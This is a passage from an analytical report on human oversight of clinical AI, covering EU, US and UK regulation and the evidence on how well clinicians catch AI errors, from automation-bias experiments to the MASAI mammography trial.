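- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
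- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

How much each ability matters depends on the function. Article 14 mentions automation bias particularly in connection with systems that give information or recommendations, such as the thyroid tool. An endocrinologist can disregard the tool's flag by not ordering a biopsy, and the software is easy to stop. With automatic renewals, reversing an output may mean recalling tablets that the pharmacy has already dispensed. Stopping the software safely also takes some planning, because patients could run out of medication unless the pending renewals went to a physician.

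Nothing in this list requires a clinician to approve each output. Article 14 does contain such a requirement for remote biometric identification, where the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The legislators could therefore have required individual confirmation in medicine, but they did not. An arrangement with a human on the loop can comply with Article 14 if that person's ability to intervene is adequate for the risk.

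### Article 26: what the hospital must do

Article 26 requires the hospital, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Authority matters because even a well-designed override is of little use if nobody on the ward is allowed to use it. The hospital must also follow the instructions for use and monitor the system's operation. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger patients, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which allows assessors to examine them later.

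The Act leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff and resources. It sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per reviewer. One could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to look at the output, but a hospital could dispute this because it is not explicit in the text.

Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* describes how the two articles work together. The manufacturer supplies an interface through which users can understand and override outputs, and instructions that explain the system's limits. The hospital must then make sure that its professionals can oversee the system effectively.

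### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as those for emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices.

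In the meantime, hospitals have a weaker duty. Article 4 of the Act, as amended, requires providers and deployers to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A general course on how language models work might satisfy this duty, but it would not by itself give someone the competence to oversee a particular device, which Article 26 will require.

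Many products will remain outside these duties after August 2028, because the Act will apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals to the European Union regulation, once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type and model also fall within this grace period. For example, if a manufacturer first sells the thyroid tool in 2027 and a private clinic buys an identical copy in 2029, neither would have duties under Articles 14 and 26 for that tool. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An assessor therefore needs the date of the first sale and a record of design changes since then.

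The Commission also published a proposal in December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, that would have largely removed AI medical devices from the Act's scope. Hogan Lovells point out that the EU's Medical Device Regulation contains no human oversight requirement, so it was unclear whether one would still apply after the change. The European Parliament and the Council did not adopt this proposal in their agreement of 7 May 2026. The resulting regulation moved only machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I, where most of the Act's provisions do not apply directly. Medical devices remain in Section A, and Articles 14 and 26 will apply to them on the dates above unless legislators decide otherwise.

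The Commission must add requirements that reflect Article 14 to the machinery legislation, but the EU regulation does not require it to carry over Article 26. If legislators later transferred medical devices on the same terms, manufacturers would still have to make oversight possible, while hospitals could lose the explicit duty to assign competent people to it.

A narrower change is already in the law. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify when providers of AI in regulated products are exempt from some of the Act's requirements because other product legislation gives equal or better protection. The Commission may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. The Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of Article 14, so the Commission would have difficulty justifying a broad exemption from that article for medical devices.

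### The US exemption for decision support

American law gives the reviewing clinician a much larger role in classification. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The test is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A software function is exempt if it meets all of these conditions:

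1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that acquires signals.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support a health care professional, or give the professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
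4. It is intended to enable the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when making a decision about an individual patient.

The thyroid tool fails the first condition because it analyses ultrasound images, so it is a device no matter how carefully endocrinologists check its output. A program that gives the same kind of advice directly to patients fails the third condition.

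The fourth condition concerns human control. The FDA's guidance recommends telling the professional what the software is for, which data it used, how its logic works (in plain language), how the developer validated it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. This information is meant to let the professional decide without relying mainly on the software, which a percentage or confidence score alone would not do. However, the statute refers to what the software is intended to enable and does not require proof that professionals perform the review.

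In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on this exemption. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single treatment recommendation instead of a list of options generally failed the third condition. The FDA reasoned that such an output could direct clinicians' judgement instead of informing it. The 2026 version introduces enforcement discretion for cases in which only one option is clinically appropriate, which means that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if the software otherwise meets the conditions.

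The FDA changed its enforcement policy, not the statute, so it could reverse the change without new legislation. A developer that relies on the policy must judge whether only one option is appropriate. Programs no longer have to offer a second-best treatment just to avoid regulation. But a physician who sees only one recommendation has nothing to compare it with, so the explanation of its basis matters more. The FDA still reads the exemption as excluding software for urgent decisions, such as an alarm for a possible stroke, because a physician who must act within minutes has little opportunity for independent review.

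The FDA's work on generative AI is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 it released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In early November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency still planned to develop a policy.

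The paper would nevertheless give the degree of human control a more explicit place in regulation. One of its two axes of risk grades how independently a function acts, as described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The grades run from information that does not direct the user, through information that directs an action, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. The other axis concerns the consequences of a wrong output, as also described in Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

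Conversational software is hard to place on the first axis. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the discussion paper raises the problem of systems that become more directive over several exchanges. A physician might ask a chatbot for the usual causes of a rash and, several exchanges later, be told to start steroids. An assessor who examined only the first answer would grade the function too low. The discussion paper also raises questions about functions used by generalists rather than by specialists. An explanation that allows a cardiologist to evaluate a recommendation may not be enough for a family doctor, so the ability to review depends on the intended user.

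### UK guidance on voice tools

In the United Kingdom, a clinician's expected review of a product's output can also help to keep the product outside medical device regulation. A recent example is ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and produces text from it. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports 2026 guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) that products intended solely for transcribing or summarising conversations, drafting letters or suggesting clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices under the current framework, though other voice products may be.

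Because of the word "solely", a product no longer fits this description if the vendor adds a feature that recommends treatment based on the conversation. The assessor must then determine whether the new function makes the product a device, even if the rest of the software has not changed.

Suppose a patient tells a general practitioner that they have stopped taking a blood thinner, but the voice tool drafting the letter writes that they have started it. The practitioner may notice the error, but a hospital doctor who later reads the letter did not hear the conversation and has no reason to doubt what it says. The MHRA advises users of unregulated voice tools to consider carefully what information and practices they need to deploy them safely. In practice, the clinic has to decide how the clinician will check the draft and whether to keep a recording for comparison.

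The legal definition of a medical device may change. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body, recommended updating it to make clearer when the law covers AI products. The commission also found that many AI products enter the lowest device class on the manufacturer's own declaration, so regulators know little about their risks and benefits. According to HTN, it also proposed that contracts between manufacturers and health care providers set out who is responsible for which risk controls. Without such terms, the clinician who reviews the drafts could be held responsible for faults that only the manufacturer can fix.

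### Article 22 and automated decisions about patients

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people, including patients, the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation responsible for the data (the controller) relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

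The rules are stricter for health data. A solely automated decision may use such data only with the patient's explicit consent or under legislation that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. A general policy that automation is acceptable would therefore not be enough for a clinic whose software refuses a referral or changes a dose by itself.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it normally does not apply when a physician considers a recommendation and then decides. European data protection authorities state in their guidelines that token human involvement is not enough. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. On this reading, Article 22 may still apply when a physician approves sixty orders at the press of a button.

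In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated a person's probability of repaying a loan before a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court did not consider health care, but a medical equivalent might be a score that nearly always determines who gets a place in a treatment programme. The vendor and the hospital would then need to examine how strongly the score influences the outcome, as well as who formally makes the decision.

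The Commission's Digital Omnibus package of November 2025 would amend Article 22 of the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the proposed GDPR changes are still under negotiation. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced the UK version of Article 22. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so the quality of the involvement is now part of the statutory test.

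### Laws that reserve decisions for clinicians

Some American states go beyond a right to human review and require a human to make the decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, governs health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, and they must consider the patient's history and circumstances.

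The restriction covers only decisions against the patient. An insurer may let software approve a hip replacement, but only a professional may refuse it. Reviewers can therefore spend their time on cases in which an error would keep a patient from treatment. However, the law does not protect patients from software that wrongly approves an operation, for which the surgeon remains responsible.

Illinois adopted a broader rule for psychotherapy in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act prohibits licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may generate treatment plans only if the professional reviews and approves them. A product that conducts therapy sessions by itself is therefore unlawful even if there is strong evidence that it is safe and performs well, whereas such evidence is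 central to a device regulator's assessment.

An assessor has to check state laws on human control separately for each place where the product is used. FDA clearance would not allow software to make decisions that Illinois law reserves for humans, and a state law requiring a therapist's approval does not determine whether the FDA regards the product as a device.

### A treatment recommender under EU and US law

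The blood pressure product's drug-suggestion function compares the patient's diagnoses, laboratory results, current medicines and recorded blood pressures with clinical guidelines. It then displays a recommendation to the physician, who decides what to prescribe.

Under the US test, the function probably meets the first condition if it uses only individual readings from the record. If it also analysed a continuous stream of measurements from a wearable sensor, it would probably fail, because the FDA treats such a stream as a pattern. The function meets the second condition because it analyses patient records and guidelines. The third condition requires the recommendation to go to a health care professional, as it does here.

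The form of the recommendation also matters. For many patients with high blood pressure, several types of drug are reasonable first choices, and a list of these options with their advantages fits the exemption. If the software names a single drug although others would do as well, the January 2026 enforcement discretion does not apply, and the function is likely to be a device. If a patient's allergies and kidney disease leave only one appropriate drug, the enforcement discretion would cover a single recommendation.

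The physician must also be able to review the basis for the software's advice. If the screen shows the relevant guideline, the laboratory values behind each option and a warning that the last potassium test is a year old, the physician can evaluate the advice independently, and the function may be exempt. If the screen shows only "amlodipine, 87% match" from a neural network trained on past prescriptions, the physician has little to review, and the developer would have difficulty arguing that it did not intend physicians to rely primarily on the software.

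If the function meets every condition, the developer can sell it without FDA review of its accuracy. The physician's review in effect replaces the regulator's check before sale. Whether this is safe depends on how physicians behave. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formal decision support from actual influence on a decision. The US exemption is worded in terms of the software's intended role, so a function could formally meet its conditions and still determine most prescriptions.

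In the EU, by contrast, all these versions are high-risk under the AI Act, because software intended to inform treatment decisions is a medical device and in this example needs assessment by a notified body. This holds whether the software lists several drugs or names one, and however freely the physician can disagree. The notified body will examine compliance with Article 14 as part of the conformity assessment. The display of guidelines and missing tests, which helps exempt the software in the United States, would count in the EU as evidence that physicians can understand and override the software.

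These duties apply from August 2028, unless the manufacturer sold the same design in the EU earlier and has not changed it significantly. The clinic would have its own duties under Article 26 on the same condition. Article 22 of the GDPR would not normally apply to the drug suggestion, because the physician makes the decision. It could apply to the product's automatic renewals, which use health data and take effect before anyone considers the individual case.

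The US approach gives developers a reason to explain their products' recommendations, and it spares simple tools an expensive assessment. Its weakness is that the developer initially decides whether the explanation is good enough. The EU approach keeps an outside check even when the physician is fully in control, but this means also assessing products whose errors a competent physician might easily catch.

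### Requiring that review be possible or that it work

Most of these laws require only that someone be able to review the output. The US exemption refers to enabling a professional, and Article 14 refers to enabling the people who oversee the system. The UK guidance depends on whether a clinician is intended to review the text. Manufacturers can meet such requirements through product design and instructions, but they do not control how many patients a clinic schedules in an hour, which affects how much time clinicians have for review.

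This is a reasonable limit on what the law can demand of a manufacturer, but it leaves open whether patients benefit. Bauer calls Article 14 a capability standard and observes that outsiders can see only the procedure, such as whether a hospital assigned and trained a reviewer. Langer and colleagues note that a hospital could satisfy a checklist covering training, awareness of automation bias and a stop button even if its reviewers miss most errors. They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

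Some of the legal text is more demanding and gives a court or regulator grounds to look beyond a signature. Article 14 requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee, and the guidelines on Article 22 do not count token human involvement. California requires a professional to make the decision and to consider the individual patient. But a professional can consider a case conscientiously and still accept a wrong recommendation.

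A law requiring human review to be effective would have to specify a result. It might require physicians using the blood pressure software under ordinary working conditions to reach a minimum detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that they notice and correct. It would also have to limit the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change, because a physician who rejected every recommendation would catch every error. None of the laws described here sets either figure. A manufacturer can show that review is possible by demonstrating the software to an assessor, but showing that review is effective would require observing physicians as they use the software on cases with known correct answers.

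## How well clinicians catch the errors of AI

The detection rate and the false override rate together show whether clinicians' review protects patients, but most research on language models in health care reports neither. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 studies, over 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure.

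### Experiments with wrong advice

The most direct way to measure how well clinicians catch AI errors is to plant some. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group also did worse with wrong suggestions, grading 45% correctly compared with 82%.

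Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They asked 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken an AI literacy course, to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. They randomised the physicians to receive either sound advice throughout or advice with errors inserted in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of useful help rather than the effect of misleading advice. Still, the result suggests that the AI literacy measures in Article 4 of the EU AI Act may not secure oversight by themselves.

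Other studies rely on errors the software makes naturally. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it did not. A gap like this can overstate automation bias, because cases the software gets wrong may also be harder for people. The clinicians tended to feel more confident with the tool switched on (p = 0.058, just short of statistical significance), but their confidence did not match the tool's accuracy.

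When the software misses a tumour, nothing on the screen prompts the clinician to look again, whereas a wrong suggestion gives them something to examine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when the AI had missed a cancer. According to the review, most evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

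Chanda and colleagues report enough detail to calculate both rates. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and then has a language model answer questions with citations. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and the cited passages, which produced 736 pairs of decisions. The researchers planted no errors, and the physicians did not know that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

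The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. According to the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physician's final answer was right in 31 of those (a detection rate of 34%). In 44 of the 92, the physician had also been wrong before seeing CORA's answer. In the other 48, the physician was right at first but switched to a wrong answer in 17.

CORA was right in the remaining 644 decisions, but the physician still ended with a wrong answer in 67 of them, a false override rate of about 10%. In most of these cases, the physician had started with a wrong answer and kept it after seeing the right one. Automation bias was therefore only part of the problem, because physicians also rejected correct advice.

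These figures come from exam-style questions, and the sample of wrong answers is small. They would not transfer to a dermatology clinic, where the physician can examine the patient and a wrong decision has consequences.

### Explanations and citations

A common proposal for helping clinicians catch errors is to provide explanations with the software's advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed patients from written cases, some with advice from a systematically biased AI model. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) reports that the biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and that explanations based on the patients' images did not significantly protect clinicians from following it.

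Citations let clinicians check an AI's answer against its source, and they helped physicians in the CORA study recognise good advice. The physicians had to judge whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer before they could revise their own. When CORA was right and the physician had first answered wrongly, physicians corrected their mistake in 93 of 121 cases (77%) if they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer, and in 17 of 50 (34%) if they thought none did.

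The effect reversed when CORA was wrong. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they found no citation supporting CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought they had found one. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can concern the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that would settle the question. The physicians didn't reliably distinguish such passages from ones that did contain it.

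The researchers behind this finding did not randomly assign good and bad citations, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may have judged the citations generously, so the ratings may partly be a result of the persuasion. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

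Heatmaps colour the parts of an image that influenced the software's diagnosis. In a study cited by Chanda and colleagues, they made radiologists defer faster to the software, whether it was right or wrong. In another study, people without medical expertise trusted answers more when the answers came with citations, even randomly chosen ones.

The US exemption for decision support described above assumes that professionals who can see the basis for a recommendation need not rely primarily on that recommendation. The physicians in the CORA study saw the basis and had to assess it, but many still gave up a correct answer. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence that an explanation helps clinicians reject wrong outputs, rather than evidence that they like it or accept more advice because of it. Chanda and colleagues suggest designs worth testing, such as a warning when the software's search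 found little, or a label that distinguishes sources that prove an answer from those that only cover the same subject.

### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

A clinician who performs better with AI may still do no better than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments across many fields, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when people alone were better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI alone was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved modern language models.

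Later trials in medicine mostly fit this pattern. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for physicians with conventional resources, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, though this comparison was exploratory. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two further randomised trials. In the first, also by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the second, by Everett and colleagues (2026), physicians consulted the AI either before or after forming an opinion. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that they did better than the AI alone.

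*Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that AI assistance has improved detection in images but not open-ended diagnosis. Its search found only the first of the trials by Goh and colleagues, and the trial by Everett and colleagues weakens its conclusion about open-ended diagnosis. *AI Consilium* also cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with language models outperformed clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, although the studies differed greatly and the risk of publication bias was substantial. It is now reasonable to expect a good language model to help physicians diagnose written cases, but there is much weaker evidence that physicians' review improves on the model's own diagnoses.

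The CORA study shows how review can lower accuracy. If the physicians had copied every answer, they would have been right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Instead, they corrected 31 errors and introduced 67, so they were right in only 82.6%. Whether review helps depends on how often physicians correct wrong answers, how often they change right answers to wrong ones, and how often the software is wrong. CORA was wrong in only one decision in eight.

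### MAI-DxO and the argument against review

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, that compared the AI system MAI-DxO with physicians. MAI-DxO works through simulated cases by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. It identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that physicians reached 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

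These results support an argument against mandatory review. In 100 of the hard cases, MAI-DxO would get 83 right and 17 wrong. A physician who corrected 5 of the errors but replaced 10 right answers with wrong ones would lower the accuracy to 78%, and patients would have to wait for the review. On this view, a law that requires a physician's approval harms the patients it is meant to protect, and the harm grows as the software improves.

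The physicians in this study, however, had to find the diagnosis themselves rather than review a proposed one. Recognising a mistake can be easier than solving the case. A physician who would never have thought of a rare metabolic disease may still notice that the proposed diagnosis doesn't fit the patient's blood count. The 36% therefore doesn't measure how often physicians would catch errors, but it does suggest that they would often lack an independent answer to compare with the software's.

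A simulation also leaves out much of what a reviewer might contribute. A prepared case contains the right patient's information, and enough of it for a diagnosis. In a clinic, someone has to notice that the medication list is two years old, or that the patient seemed to misunderstand the question about chest pain. A diagnostic score does not measure whether the patient would refuse treatment, like the frail thyroid patient described earlier.

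A sample of 304 cases can also miss rare errors. If a type of error occurred in none of them, it could still occur in up to about 1% of similar cases (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by 304). In a hospital that used the system for 50,000 patients a year, that could be about 500 patients a year.

Another study, published in *Science* in spring 2026, weakens the first part of this reply. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on actual emergency department cases. They assessed diagnoses at three points, from triage to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnosis was correct or close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.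 The model's lead over physicians thus extends to real patients' records. But the model worked from information that staff had already gathered, so the study does not show what happens when that information is wrong.

The reply also doesn't prove that clinicians catch rare failures or missing context, and they may well miss these too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model already in clinical use that distinguished poorly between patients who would and would not develop sepsis. Its area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Researchers found this by validating the model on a hospital's data, but routine use had not revealed it. A physician who sees one alert at a time has little chance of noticing that a model performs badly on average.

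Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO. EconoTimes reports that researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. The study will test the system outside a simulation, but it will not measure how well physicians correct its diagnoses. To measure that, a trial would need one group in which physicians review MAI-DxO's conclusions, another in which they do not, and independent experts to establish the correct diagnoses.

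### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that clinicians and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, 2026). The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which led the study.

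*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) gives the final results. The table combines them with the detection figures from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
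| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. AusDoc's headline about a 12% cut in interval cancers, those that surface between screenings, overstates the result. The ratio of interval cancer rates between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial showed that the AI arrangement was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better. The trial did not examine overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

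Several features of the workflow may explain the success. The software marked a place on the image, so the radiologist could judge the finding there right away. Radiologists are also trained to read mammograms without AI, so they could form their own opinion. The risk score directed second readers, who are scarce, to the women most likely to have cancer. Because MASAI tested these features together, it cannot show which mattered most.

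Most women in the trial's AI group had fewer human readers than usual, yet screening found more cancers. The amount of review mattered less than which cases received it. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it didn't measure how much the remaining radiologist added.

Colonoscopy software marks possible polyps on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a trial of 685 patients in which the software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The endoscopist can check for a false alarm by looking more closely at the bowel wall. Most of the gain was in small adenomas, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients developed cancer.

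### Whether long use weakens unaided skill

To catch what the software misses, a clinician must notice it without help. If years of assistance weaken that ability, the clinician's review becomes less valuable even though the procedure stays the same.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported the first prominent evidence of such a loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At four Polish centres, the share of colonoscopies performed without AI that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a summary for gastroenterologists, that the study was observational. Other changes between the two periods, such as in patient mix or workload, could have contributed to the drop.

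In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

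The seven less experienced endoscopists found such polyps in 31.9% of colonoscopies before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate afterwards was no different from the rate before. For the six experienced endoscopists, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. The software helped the less experienced group while they were using it, and neither group clearly gained or lost unaided skill.

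The two studies are hard but not impossible to reconcile. Pedersen and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.93 for experienced endoscopists, where 1 would mean no change, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figures correspond to an unadjusted odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside that interval, but a smaller loss of skill would be compatible with the Norwegian data. The studies also counted different things, since an adenoma can be smaller than 5 millimetres. Three of the seven less experienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes their results imprecise.

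The two studies together neither establish that clinicians lose skill nor rule it out. Both followed people who had learned colonoscopy before they used the software, so they do not show whether trainees who have always worked with AI will learn to find polyps without it.

### Where review has worked and where it has not

Review works best when clinicians can check the output against evidence they know how to read. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. They had the tissue in front of them, and the displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations, and only 12 met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Accuracy improved more often than it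 fell. The other 108 wrong predictions may include cases that the pathologists would have misdiagnosed anyway, so these figures do not show that they caught 90% of the AI's errors.

Expertise in the task protects clinicians against AI errors better than general knowledge about AI does. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation of breast imaging decisions, compared residents at two levels of training. The odds of automation bias among the more advanced residents were about a tenth of those among the juniors. The size of this effect is very uncertain because the simulation included only 20 residents and used written descriptions instead of images. But its direction agrees with the results from planted errors in mammography, where experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions less often.

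Clinicians' review has worked badly when the software gave a finished conclusion that they could not have reached themselves, or supported a wrong one with plausible evidence. There is little evidence that having clinicians commit to an answer before they see the software's stops them from making wrong changes to it. *Augmentation or erosion?* includes this step in its description of well-calibrated reliance, but offers that description as a framework, not a finding. The physicians in the CORA study did answer first, and still gave up a third of their correct answers when CORA contradicted them. Everett and colleagues found benefits whether clinicians answered before or after seeing the software's answer. Answering first is still useful for testing, because it lets an assessor see when clinicians change their minds.

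*From model failure to system harm* mentions another approach, which reduces automation bias by withholding selected AI recommendations. This moves part of the responsibility from the reviewer to whoever decides which recommendations to withhold, and that selection would also need testing.

It is easier to show that an AI has not unduly influenced clinicians than to show that they review its output well. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by physicians who had received the chatbot's assessment from notes by physicians who had not, and it did little better than chance. The physicians had apparently not just copied the chatbot. We cannot tell from this comparison whether they read the assessments closely or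 would have noticed a wrong one.

Most of the experiments on wrong advice also differ from clinical work in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Errors were often far more common than they would be in an approved product. Participants who see several bad suggestions in an hour may become suspicious, whereas a physician who has seen 500 good ones may stop checking. A UK regulatory sandbox has reported that scrutiny declines with use. But a participant answering questions online has less reason to be careful than a physician with a patient in the room.

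## Using the degree of control to decide how much proof is needed

Clinicians catch some AI errors but miss many others, so a regulator has to decide how far a manufacturer may rely on clinicians' review. If a physician will look at every output before anyone acts on it, the manufacturer could argue that the software needs less proof before sale than software that acts alone. EU law gives no direct answer. Every medical device needs a clinical evaluation whatever its risk class, as *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety* explains, and the manufacturer's clinical evidence must be "sufficient". Fraser, Buccheri and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices*, observe that the law does not make clear what is sufficient. Notified bodies may not advise manufacturers in advance on which study designs they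 would accept, so manufacturers cannot easily predict what evidence the bodies will demand.

### Whether software informs, drives or diagnoses

The IMDRF, through which national device regulators coordinate their rules, published risk categories for software in 2014. The software's category, from I to IV (the highest), depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what its output is used for. The FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* explains that the categories reflect how vital accurate information is for avoiding death, long-term disability or other serious harm.

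| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

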